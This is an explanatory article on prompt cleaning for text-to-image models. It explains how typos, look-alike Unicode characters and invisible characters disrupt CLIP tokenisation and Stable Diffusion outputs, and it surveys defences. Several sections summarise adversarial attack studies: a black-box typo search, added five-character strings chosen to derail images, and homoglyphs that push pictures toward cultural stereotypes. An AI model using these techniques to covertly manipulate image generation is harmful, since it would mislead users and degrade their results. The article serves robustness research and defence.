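# Cleaning text-to-image prompts: spell-checking, glyph normalisation and their limits

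## How an error in a prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, both from 2022, made such models popular, and much of the research on misspelled prompts still concerns those two. People make mistakes when they type prompts, such as putting letters in the wrong order, typing a zero instead of an o, or using a word that sounds like the right one. Some of these mistakes don't affect the picture, but others change what it shows. Prompt cleaning means checking or repairing the text before the model receives it, without changing the model. In research on attacks, this is called a preprocessing defence.

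The prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" can illustrate the whole process. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* with three misspelled variants, in which "red" becomes "rde", "rêd" and "read".

### From characters to pixels

Most experiments use Stable Diffusion because anyone can download and run it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts. Before these parts run, a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The tokeniser passes on only these numbers, not the letters.

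The text encoder turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of values, and adjusts that vector based on other tokens in the prompt. An error in one word can therefore shift the vectors of correctly spelled words. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text to give an image and a matching description similar vectors.

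Generation starts from random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the current state, removes some of it, and repeats. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the final state into pixels.

The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. For each region of the unfinished picture, the network computes a weighted mixture of the token vectors and uses it to update that region. A region turning into sky should draw mostly on "blue" and "sky". If a misspelling splits "sky" into two odd fragments, the region receives a different mixture.

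A further ingredient, classifier-free guidance, bears directly on errors. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise: ε(z, c), given the current state z and the prompt's vectors c, and ε(z, ∅), given an empty prompt. It combines them with a factor α greater than 1:

ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

When the vectors c′ of a misspelled prompt replace c, the result for the same state z changes by α · [ε(z, c′) − ε(z, c)]. Guidance therefore multiplies the difference the error makes by α at every step. For harmless typos, this difference is presumably close to zero.

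How far an error moves the CLIP vector of the whole prompt may not predict how much it damages the image. Gao and colleagues searched for errors that changed the images while keeping this vector close to the original. They concluded that, for a given shift in the vector, these errors damaged the images more than errors aimed at the encoder alone. This result is suggestive at best, because they describe the encoder-only search as having the steepest slope in one sentence and the shallowest in the next.

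Newer models use different text encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that SDXL, the successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, has two CLIP text encoders instead of one. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a larger language model from Google, and Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's Gemma-2-2B. How much the encoder contributes is also disputed. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced the encoder's context-dependent vectors with one vector per word plus a tag for its position, and the pictures stayed faithful to the prompt. It concludes that the image model does most of the linguistic decoding. If so, recovery from a typo would also happen largely in the image model, and testing a CLIP encoder on its own would not be enough to establish how a current system behaves.

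### What the tokeniser does to a misspelled word

CLIP's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding. In the MindFormers model library, it tidies the text, converts it to lower case, splits it into words and turns each word into bytes. It then repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, starting from single bytes, according to a fixed table learned from a large body of text. Common words end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces. In the sample output of deno.land/x's *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, "magnificent" is the single token 10724, while "magnificently" is two different tokens, 9725 and 2922.

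The tokeniser gives the common word "red" its own number. Each number stands for one fixed string of characters, so "rde" must be encoded differently, for instance as "r" and "de". The exact split depends on the merge table, and running the tokeniser shows it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), *TokSuite* (2025) and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) include examples of what typically happens in language models, whose tokenisers work on similar principles.

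| Intended word (one token) | Typed | Resulting pieces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | youneg | you + neg | *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* |
| doctor | doctro | doc + tro (mBERT); do + ct + ro (Llama 3.2) | *TokSuite* |
| development | develoment | de + vel + oment | *From Tokens to Words* |
| development | develfopment | dev + elf + op + ment | *From Tokens to Words* |

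An image model can draw something from a word fragment, such as the stray "elf" in the last row. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment by Raphaël Millière, who joined pieces of words from different languages into invented words and found that DALL-E 2 still drew recognisable concepts from them. A misspelling therefore removes the token for the intended word and may also add fragments that evoke something else.

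The encoder also cannot use a word's letters to guess what was meant. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) calls the encoders of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen "character-blind", since token numbers carry no information about spelling. Language models can still learn some spelling. The same paper cites work in which two of them, after training on the task, correctly spelled about a third of tokens they had not practised on. But newer image models still make spelling errors. *Imag-Eval* (2026) asked image models to render deliberately misspelled text inside the picture, and its inspection of failures found a different misspelling from the requested one in 30% of cases.

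None of this produces a warning. A user on the Hugging Face forum, in *Urgent! Weird behavior of CLIPTokenizer when encoding out of vocabulary /non-English text*, wanted to detect foreign-language sentences by counting "unknown" tokens, but found that CLIP's tokeniser maps such text to known pieces instead. A developer cannot rely on the tokeniser to flag "rde" either.

Typos also make the input longer. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) added typos at a rate of 40% to the input of BERT, a language model from 2018, and its token sequences grew by nearly 30%. BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on one test and 23.7% on another. PIXEL, a model that reads text as a rendered image and so has no tokens to break, lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The two models differ in more than their input, but the gap is consistent with fragmentation causing much of the loss in text models. For image models, the extra length matters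 mainly when the prompt is near the token limit. The documentation of Sogni, an image-generation service, gives Stable Diffusion's window as 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, and some of the service's machines would drop anything beyond it. The ten-word ball prompt is far below that limit, but a seventy-word prompt with a handful of typos could lose its last phrase.

### Families of error

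Gao and colleagues sort human errors by their origin. A typo is a typing slip, for which they list seven single-character operations: deleting, inserting, replacing, swapping, repeating, changing case and adding a space. A glyph error replaces a character with one that looks like it. A phonetic error changes the spelling but roughly keeps the sound.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original text into a variant. The typo variant has a distance of three, because changing "red" to "rde" takes two replacements and changing "sky" to "skky" takes one insertion. Some versions of the measure count a swap of neighbouring characters as one edit, which would make the distance two. The glyph variant has a distance of two, because it replaces e with ê and o with 0.

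| Variant of the prompt | Family | Edit distance | Edit distance after lower-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky. | typo | 3 | 3 |
| A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky. | glyph | 2 | 2 |
| A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY. | phonetic | 4 | 1 |

Each variant changes two words out of ten, a perturbation rate of 20%. For Stable Diffusion, however, the phonetic variant contains only one error, because CLIP's tokeniser converts all text to lower case and "SKY" and "sky" yield the same token. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used CLIP to search a video collection and found that upper-case and lower-case queries returned identical rankings for most of the models they tried. Any test on a CLIP-based model that counts changes of case as errors will overstate the model's robustness.

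"Read" for "red" is also a real-word error, meaning that the mistake forms another correctly spelled word. "Read" is common enough to have its own token, so it isn't fragmented, and the encoder receives an intact token for the wrong word. Some real-word errors are typing slips rather than phonetic mistakes, as when hitting the wrong key turns "ball" into "bell".

Experiments also differ in how they pick errors. Random errors come from chance, like most human slips, while chosen errors come from a search for those that do the most damage. Gao and colleagues ran such a search with access only to the model's pictures. They removed each word in turn to see which removal changed the images most, then tried five random alterations of that word and kept the most damaging one. If the damage was still too small, they moved on to the next word. A person might make any one of these alterations but would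 rarely hit on the combination, and when the researchers altered important words by intuition, many of the prompts still gave correct images.

A random typo can do much less harm than one chosen to do the most damage. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), which tested a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, one typo in a randomly picked word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, while one typo in the word that mattered most to the model lowered it to 69.0%. These figures come from an old language model and do not carry over to image models, but the need to measure the two kinds of error separately does. *ProTIP* (2024) makes the same distinction for image models, between the worst error available and the probability that a random one does harm. Searches that limit only the edit distance produce errors even less like ordinary typing, such as the stop "si$gn" mounted "upsixde-down" in *Robustness in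 Both Domains*. A cleaning step for the general public should handle random errors first.

### Scoring the picture

Experimenters need a number for how well a picture fits its prompt, and the usual choice is the CLIP score. CLIP turns the text into a vector t and the image into a vector v, and the score is

max(100 · cos(t, v), 0)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. In practice nothing comes near 100. Correctly spelled prompts in the experiments of Gao and colleagues averaged between 25 and 29, depending on the dataset, so a drop of four points is considerable. The text vector must come from the original prompt. Scoring a picture against "A rde ball" would ask whether it matches what CLIP makes of the misspelling, which is no use to someone who wanted a red ball.

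Image generation starts from random noise, so two runs of the same correct prompt give different images with different scores. A typo changes the distribution of these images, and comparing one image per prompt cannot separate its effect from that of the starting noise. Gao and colleagues therefore averaged the score over 15 images per prompt. The mean score varies by chance about a quarter as much as the score of a single image.

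The CLIP score has the same weaknesses as CLIP. Tran and Rossetto review evidence that CLIP handles word order, negation and counting poorly; on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in different orders, models of this type do little better than chance. For the prompt "a red ball on green grass", a picture of a green ball on red grass might therefore score almost as well as a correct one, although a user would notice the swapped colours. In their own experiment, which ran 190 queries against about a million video frames, adding a full stop to the end of a query was enough to change the ranking. Where CLIP is also the image model's text encoder, the score and the image model may share weaknesses. Small differences in CLIP score need a second check by people or by a different kind of model.

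### Where a cleaning step sits

Cleaning takes place after the user types a prompt and before the prompt is split into tokens. OpenAI's tokeniser code, reproduced in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, already does a little of this. It uses a library to repair garbled character encodings, decodes HTML character codes and tidies spaces, but it does not correct misspellings such as "rde" for "red".

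Filters against forbidden content occupy the same place as prompt cleaning, and some also rewrite the prompt. GuardT2I, one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues survey, turns garbled prompts into plain language to check them against a blacklist. It is meant to stop people who are trying to get a forbidden picture, whereas prompt cleaning helps honest users get the picture they meant to describe. Cleaning fails if it leaves the error in or alters something that was right. Filters have had far more attention. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2024, found no defence for prompts with small spelling errors.

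Cleaning works best when it corrects characters first, then words, then meaning. A spelling corrector given "rêd ball 0n" directly could not reliably choose the right words, because "red", "rid" and "rod" are all one edit from "rêd", and "on", "in" and "an" are all one edit from "0n". Applying a table of look-alike characters first turns these into "red" and "on". "Rde" and "skky" contain only ordinary letters, so they are left for the spelling corrector. It must also consider how likely each word is, since edit distance alone would favour "ride", one edit from "rde", over "red", which is two.

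"Read ball" passes through glyph normalisation and spell-checking unchanged, because every character is normal and every word is in the dictionary. Only the context shows that "read" should be "red", and a step that judges context can change anything in the prompt. This is risky because in Tran and Rossetto's retrieval tests, synonyms and paraphrases disturbed CLIP's rankings much more than typos did, even though the meaning stayed the same. The tests didn't cover image generation, but they are a good reason to let the earlier stages fix what they can and leave as little as possible to rewriting.

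## Measuring the damage before choosing a defence

Every cleaning stage takes time and can spoil a prompt that was already right, so developers should first find out which errors change the pictures their model produces. Testing random errors measures the average harm, while searching for the worst errors gives an idea of how bad it can get. Most published numbers for image models come from searches. The most detailed are from Gao and colleagues, who worked mainly on Stable Diffusion and give only a few example pictures for DALL-E 2. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues list no attack besides Gao and colleagues' that tries to spoil the picture without using the model's internals.

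### How the search works

Gao and colleagues compare p(x | c), the distribution of possible pictures for the correct prompt c, with the distribution for a misspelled prompt c′. They look for the c′ that solves

maximise D(p(x | c′), p(x | c)), subject to d(c, c′) ≤ ε

Here D is the distance between the two distributions of pictures, d is the distance between the two texts, and ε is the largest permitted change to the text. Nobody can write down p(x | c) for a diffusion model, so the researchers generate a batch of pictures from each prompt and estimate D from the batches.

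The search uses D to rank the words by how much deleting each one changes the pictures, and to pick the worst of the five trial misspellings. For the ball prompt, the ranking takes ten shortened prompts, and deleting "ball" should change the pictures far more than deleting "a". Each trial misspelling applies a random operation from the error family being tested to a random character of the word. The search stops when D passes a preset threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

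The ranking is useful even without the rest of the search. It requires generating one batch of pictures per word, plus one for the full prompt, and it shows which words a cleaning step most needs to get right.

The outcome depends on how the researchers define D. They tried four definitions, and two of them worked best. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares pictures with other pictures. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and κ, the cosine between two vectors, measures how similar two pictures are:

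MMD² = mean κ(misspelled, misspelled) + mean κ(clean, clean) − 2 · mean κ(misspelled, clean)

Suppose the correct prompt gives red balls and the misspelled one gives blue balls. Pictures from the same batch then resemble each other more than pictures from different batches do, so MMD is large. If the typo makes no difference, the three averages are about equal and cancel out, so MMD is close to zero.

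The two-sample test uses CLIP to score each picture against the original prompt, then applies a t-test to the two sets of scores. For batches of N pictures with mean scores m and m′ and standard deviations s and s′, the usual statistic is

t = (m − m′) / √((s² + s′²) / N)

With 15 pictures per batch and scores that vary by about three points from picture to picture, a four-point drop in the average score gives a t-statistic of about 3.7, which would rarely happen by chance. A one-point drop gives about 0.9, which could easily happen by chance.

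MMD increases with any consistent change in the pictures, even one the user wouldn't mind, such as a different camera angle. The t-test responds to a poorer match with the prompt, which is closer to what users care about, but it shares CLIP's weaknesses and could miss swapped colours. Both need batches of pictures. When Gao and colleagues replaced the t-test with the score of a single picture, the search found typos that did less damage.

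### Results on Stable Diffusion

The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of four sources: ChatGPT, machine-written captions from LAION-COCO, photo captions from the SBU Corpus, and *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of 1.8 million unique prompts from real Stable Diffusion users. The DiffusionDB prompts are the closest to everyday use, and their average CLIP score before the attack was 29.17.

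| Definition of D | Error family | CLIP score after | Edit distance, whole prompt | Success according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | typo | 22.70 | 2.29 | 76.64% |
| Two-sample test | glyph | 22.71 | 1.81 | 76.64% |
| Two-sample test | phonetic | 22.91 | 5.04 | 75.51% |
| MMD | typo | 24.94 | 1.75 | 72.77% |
| MMD | glyph | 24.81 | 1.29 | 73.53% |
| MMD | phonetic | 26.71 | 4.27 | 70.09% |

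With the two-sample test, the three families end within about 0.2 points of each other. This doesn't show that they are equally harmful, because the search stops once the damage passes a threshold. The families differ more in how many edits they needed to reach it. Glyph errors needed the fewest and phonetic errors the most, although changes of case, which CLIP's tokeniser undoes, probably inflate the phonetic figure.

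A separate experiment compared the families more fairly by fixing the perturbation rate. On the SBU captions, glyph errors lowered the CLIP score fastest, followed by typos and then phonetic errors. Gao and colleagues suggest that a glyph error completely disrupts the vector of the original word. This is plausible because a letter such as ê takes up two bytes instead of one and seldom occurs inside English words, so CLIP's tokeniser is unlikely to have a familiar piece that contains it. Common typos do occur in web captions, and CLIP may have learned some of them during training. Some typos and phonetic errors are also harmless because they only change case. Look-alike letters from other scripts can also pull the picture towards a particular culture, which the next section covers.

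Three people rated how well the pictures matched the original prompt before and after the attack. An attack counted as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. The researchers left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which makes the success rate look higher. They write that the human score is at least 75%, which is true of the two-sample test (the lowest figure is 75.51%) but not of MMD, where all three DiffusionDB figures are below 75% and the lowest is 70.09%.

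The human ratings also suggest that the size of a drop in CLIP score poorly predicts how much damage people see. Phonetic errors lowered the score by 6.3 points with the two-sample test and by only 2.5 points with MMD, yet the success rates were similar, at 75.51% and 70.09%. This may be partly because the two-sample search directly optimises for a lower CLIP score. Gao and colleagues evaluated the results with a different CLIP model, but it is closely related to the one that guided the search.

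Their conclusion that the ChatGPT prompts and the LAION-COCO captions are more vulnerable than the other two sets has weak support. The ChatGPT prompts lost the fewest CLIP points in every family and with both definitions of D, although human raters judged attacks on them successful more often than attacks on the DiffusionDB prompts.

The search takes too much computing time for routine use. Each combination of error family, definition of D and prompt set took about three days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 45 minutes per prompt. A developer could still run it on a few dozen typical prompts before deciding what to build.

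### Chosen errors compared with random ones

The figures in the table measure the harm from deliberately chosen errors, not from an average typo. For typos in DiffusionDB prompts, the two-sample search generated about 17 batches of pictures per prompt, around 11 to rank the words and the other six or seven to try out misspellings. At five trials per word, altering one or two words was usually enough, but the search targeted the most important words and used the worst misspellings it could find.

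Gao and colleagues included random errors in the experiment with fixed perturbation rates. When up to half of the words in the ChatGPT prompts were altered with typos or glyph errors, the best searches lowered the CLIP score more than twice as fast as random errors did. On the SBU captions, even random errors in every word did less damage than the searches.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) found a much larger gap in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*. They left the prompt intact and added a five-character "word" at the end. To find the most harmful one, they looked for the string that moved the prompt's CLIP vector furthest from its original direction. This search needs only the text encoder and generates no pictures, so it takes far less computation than the search by Gao and colleagues. They tested the strings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and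 ten pictures per prompt.

| Five characters added to the prompt | CLIP score (× 100) |
|---|---|
| none | 27.7 |
| random | 27.1 |
| chosen by greedy search | 25.5 |
| chosen by gradient-based search | 22.6 |
| chosen by genetic algorithm | 20.3 |

Random characters lowered the score by 0.6 points, which is hard to tell from chance with so few prompts. The best search lowered it by 7.4 points, about twelve times as much. A developer who saw only one of these figures would conclude either that stray characters hardly matter or that the model is very fragile.

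It can also be hard to tell from the text which errors are dangerous or why, so they need to be tested by generating pictures. For "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the search found a string beginning with "E$9", and the pictures lost the bicycle and seemed to drift towards the robot in the film *WALL-E*. The model combining "wall" with the "E" doesn't seem to explain the damage, because the score changed little when Zhuang and colleagues tried similar edits. The original prompt scored 29.3, adding just an "E" gave 29.7, adding "WALLE" gave 29.1, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" gave 28.5. The full string brought the score down to 21.7.

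Nobody types such a string by accident, so the result matters more for protection against attackers than for helping ordinary users.

### Typo tests on other models

The first tests to include misspellings treated them as one category among many. DrawBench, a set of test prompts that Google published with its Imagen model in 2022, has a category of misspelled prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEIM, a much larger benchmark, and evaluated 26 models on 12 aspects, including robustness. To test robustness, the researchers added typos to captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and measured how far scores such as the CLIP score changed from those for the correct captions. They also reused nine categories of DrawBench prompts, but not the misspellings. The models are those available in July 2023,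 so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but one general finding still matters here. Automatic scores agreed only weakly with human ratings, particularly on realism and beauty.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures. Its benchmark, TrustGen, compares CLIP scores for eight models before and after changes to the prompt that are meant to preserve its meaning. Simple programs make some of the changes and a language model makes the others.

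| Model | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Change | Published robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | −1.37 | 92.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | 32.58 | −0.86 | 94.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | −0.69 | 93.48 |
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | −0.44 | 94.77 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | −0.27 | 94.44 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | −0.05 | 94.73 |
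| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | +0.09 | 94.34 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | +0.19 | 94.42 |

The robustness score in the last column is

(1 − |score before − score after| / score before) × 100

Huang and colleagues in one sentence describe a higher score as greater sensitivity, but by their own formula it means greater stability. The scores also don't follow from the averages in the table, which would give FLUX 1.1 Pro 99.8 rather than 94.73. They probably applied the formula to each prompt and then averaged the results. Rises and falls would then both count as instability, as would ordinary variation between two runs of the same prompt, so a model that ignored every typo would still score below 100. The gap between 92.98 and 94.77 is small enough that much of it could be noise, so the change in average CLIP score is the better figure to use.

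These changes are small. The largest is 1.37 points, compared with more than six points for DiffusionDB prompts under the two-sample search. But the two studies differ too much to show that newer models have largely solved the problem. TrustGen didn't search for the worst errors, and it gives only one result per model for all types of change combined, so typos might do more harm than the average change does.

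An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If one typo in twenty ruins the picture and lowers its score by six points while the other nineteen have no effect, the average falls by only 0.3 points. A developer also needs to know how often an error does serious harm, a probability that *ProTIP* estimates.

TrustGen doesn't settle whether newer text encoders help. If the versions in the table keep the mix of CLIP and T5 used in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the encoder alone can't explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lost 0.86 points and FLUX 1.1 Pro only 0.05.

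The other recent tests do little to fill this gap. *Imag-Eval* covers six models, including FLUX 1.0-dev and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and adds typos and synonyms to some prompts. It reports the effect of typos only on lettering inside the picture, which strayed further from the requested text at most difficulty levels. These results combine all the models, and every picture uses the same random seed. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) lists misspellings among the failures of a latent consistency model, a fast type of image generator, both before and after fine-tuning, but its only evidence is a few example pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* tested SDXL with deliberately chosen character edits to evaluate retrained text encoders. No published test seems to isolate ordinary typos in a model with a T5 or language-model encoder and measure whether the right objects and colours still appear.

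Developers can run such a test themselves by first generating two batches of pictures from each correct prompt, using different starting noise. The difference between the batches' scores shows how much the score varies without any error. They then put one random error into each prompt, testing each error family separately, and generate another batch. Only a fall that clearly exceeds the normal variation counts as damage. Reusing the starting noise of one of the clean batches makes the comparison more precise, because part of the random variation cancels out. People should also look at a sample of the pictures, because CLIP scores follow human judgement only loosely.

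### How often people misspell image prompts

The value of a cleaning stage depends on how common the errors it fixes are and how much harm they do. Glyph errors may do the most damage per word, but few people who write in English type "rêd" by accident. A milder error that occurs in one prompt in ten could spoil more pictures.

No one seems to have published a count of misspellings in image prompts, even though large logs have been available since 2022. The most thorough analysis of these logs, *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023), covers more than two million prompts from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and an earlier family of models, but it doesn't count spelling errors. The closest it comes is a list of the words users most often replaced between one prompt and the next, which includes three corrections of "aphrodesiac" to "aphrodisiac".

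The nearest available figure for typos in image prompts comes from *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers wrote for language models. It estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo. The estimate starts from nearly 28,000 errors that a spell-checker found in the English prompts. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. Two researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real mistakes. Image prompts could have more or fewer typos. Programmers may check a prompt that goes into their software more carefully than someone trying out an idea for a picture would.

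The hand check found that, even after filtering, at least 60% of the words the spell-checker flagged were not errors. Image prompts would probably cause even more false alarms because they are full of artists' names and software terms. Xie and colleagues found that only 43% of DiffusionDB's vocabulary appeared in a million captions from LAION-400M, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Some of the missing words must be misspellings, but nobody knows how many.

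Image prompts are also long, which gives people more chances to make mistakes. The median prompt in DiffusionDB has 26 terms, counting punctuation marks. If one word in a hundred contained an error and the errors were independent, 23% of 26-word prompts would contain at least one. The DiffusionDB prompts that Gao and colleagues attacked were much shorter, averaging about 11 words. One misspelled word may do less harm in a longer prompt, where it makes up a smaller part of the description, so their results may overstate the damage to typical prompts.

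A developer with access to prompt logs could estimate the error rate in two ways. The first is to repeat the *PromptSet* procedure by running a spell-checker and checking a sample of the flagged words by hand. This method misses real-word errors such as "read" for "red". The second is to look for consecutive prompts from the same user that differ in one word by one or two letters. Some of these pairs will be deliberate changes, such as "man" to "men", but many should be corrections, including corrections of real-word errors. The second method misses errors that users never noticed or didn't bother to fix.

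## Checking and normalising characters

Computers store each character of a prompt as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. Latin A is U+0041, Greek Α is U+0391 and Cyrillic А is U+0410. They look the same on a screen, but the tokeniser receives three different characters. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. The first stage of prompt cleaning looks for homoglyphs and invisible characters, before a spelling corrector checks the words.

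In an honest user's prompt, most of these characters probably come from copied text or from a keyboard set to another language. A website that offers ready-made prompts could also insert them on purpose, and its users would probably not notice.

### What one look-alike letter does to the picture

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues replaced single characters in short prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, usually in an unimportant word such as "a" or "of". The prompt "A city in bright sunshine" normally produced cities in various styles. When the opening A was Greek, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of its four pictures resembled Athens. When it was the Scandinavian Å, the pictures showed small, colourful houses by the water. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the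 o in "of" with a round Korean, Oriya or Arabic character produced women with faces, clothes and jewellery stereotypical of the matching culture.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects such as food and clothing. They inserted the foreign character as an extra word, to keep the existing words intact, and generated 100 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each picture showed the culture in question. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers without and with the character.

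| Inserted character | People | Buildings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο (U+03BF) | 0.8 → 9.8 | 6.9 → 54.5 | 8.9 → 43.3 |
| Cyrillic о (U+043E) | 0.5 → 1.3 | 0 → 10.5 | 1.9 → 8.9 |
| Arabic ه (U+0647) | 4.7 → 45.4 | 0 → 39.1 | 15.8 → 60.0 |
| Korean ㅇ (U+3147) | 0.8 → 67.7 | 0 → 3.4 | 21.8 → 55.7 |
| "African" ọ (U+1ECD) | 12.3 → 99.1 | 0.9 → 34.8 | 19.7 → 64.1 |

BLIP-2 has its own stereotypes about what Korean or African people look like, so the exact percentages mean little. The researchers also used a second measure, which they call Relative Bias. It is the average over all pictures of

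[S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

where S is the similarity according to a CLIP model, x is a picture from the clean prompt, x̃ is a picture from the prompt with the extra character, and z is the prompt with the culture spelled out, such as "A Greek city in bright sunshine". A value of 50% means that the character made the pictures half as similar again to that description. This measure showed much the same pattern as BLIP-2.

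A character that stands alone may act on the model like an adjective, and a letter inside a longer word could have less effect. The prompts were also very short. Struppek and colleagues note that the bias can fade as prompts get more complex, and that a celebrity's name or a stated hair colour can override it. Real users' prompts tend to be longer, so the effect on them is probably smaller than the table suggests. The bias also varies between models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 it almost vanished for the Cyrillic character and for ọ, but seemed to grow for the Korean one.

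The researchers traced the bias to the text encoder. They subtracted CLIP's vector for "o" from its vector for "ㅇ" and added the difference to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures then looked Korean, although the prompt's text had not changed.

They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether a model links two groups of words to two groups of attributes. For Greek, the attributes were ten Latin letters and ten Greek letters. The words were seven Western terms, such as "American" and "Berlin", and seven Greek ones, such as "Athens" and "Crete". For each word w, the test computes

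s(w) = mean cos(w, Latin letters) − mean cos(w, Greek letters)

The effect size d is the average s of the Western words minus the average s of the Greek words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all 14 words. It cannot exceed 2.

| Script | CLIP, effect size | CLIP, p-value | Multilingual CLIP, effect size | Multilingual CLIP, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
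| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.0210 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Fourteen words can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, and one in 3,432 is 0.0003, so for three of the scripts the link was about as clear as a test of this size can show. The effect may be smaller for the African characters because other languages also use them. For example, ọ also occurs in Vietnamese, and it pushed DALL-E 2 towards Vietnamese pictures but Stable Diffusion towards African ones.

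Multilingual CLIP, an encoder trained on text in a hundred languages, showed no significant link for any script, but the test used too few words to rule out a weak one. Stable Diffusion cannot use this encoder directly, because the encoder's vectors don't match the ones the image model learned to use. Struppek and colleagues therefore tested AltDiffusion-m18, a similar image model that supports 18 languages. The bias was smaller for most characters, but the Korean one still had a notable effect. Multilingual training seems to help without removing the need to check characters.

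### A procedure for checking characters

**Decoding** comes first, because later steps would treat stray characters from encoding errors or HTML codes as real letters. If one program saves "rêd" in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and another reads it as the older Latin-1, the prompt becomes "rÃªd". The cleaning step should undo this and convert HTML codes such as "&ecirc;" back into characters.

The next step is to remove **invisible and control characters**. Text copied from a web page can contain invisible characters such as soft hyphens (U+00AD) or zero-width spaces (U+200B). CLIP's tokeniser separates letters from other symbols, so a zero-width space in the middle of "red" splits the word. No one seems to have tested how much this harms pictures, but language systems are clearly vulnerable. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher and colleagues attacked translation systems and text classifiers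 with invisible characters, homoglyphs, and control characters that reorder or delete text. A single such change could considerably lower a system's performance.

Some invisible characters have a function, so deleting them all would damage text in other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2025) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and "names" without it. The name "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D) to display correctly. Many emoji, such as the woman astronaut, are two simpler emoji linked by a joiner. A workable rule for English prompts is to delete these two characters only between Latin letters.

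**Unicode normalisation** gives equivalent text a single form. A program can store ê as one character (U+00EA) or as a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0302). The form called NFC turns the second version into the first. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants of a character with the ordinary one. For example, it turns the full-width letter Ａ (U+FF21), common in East Asian text, into A, and the bold or script letters people paste from social media into plain ones.

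NFKC loses some information. It changes "m²" to "m2" and "™" to "TM", which matters if the user wants those characters in a sign or a logo. Text in quotation marks should therefore get only NFC, and the later repairs should skip it.

Neither form changes the Greek and Cyrillic letters. Normalisation merges only characters that Unicode defines as equivalent, and Greek Α is a separate letter that only looks like Latin A. In Python, for example, `unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "Α")` returns the Greek letter unchanged.

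**Detecting mixed scripts** finds lookalike letters from other scripts. Unicode records which scripts use each character, and a word is mixed if no single script covers all its characters, as in "Rеd" with a Cyrillic е. Digits and punctuation count as part of every script, so "0n" passes. So does a word that combines ordinary letters with mathematical ones such as 𝗋, which is a reason to apply NFKC first.

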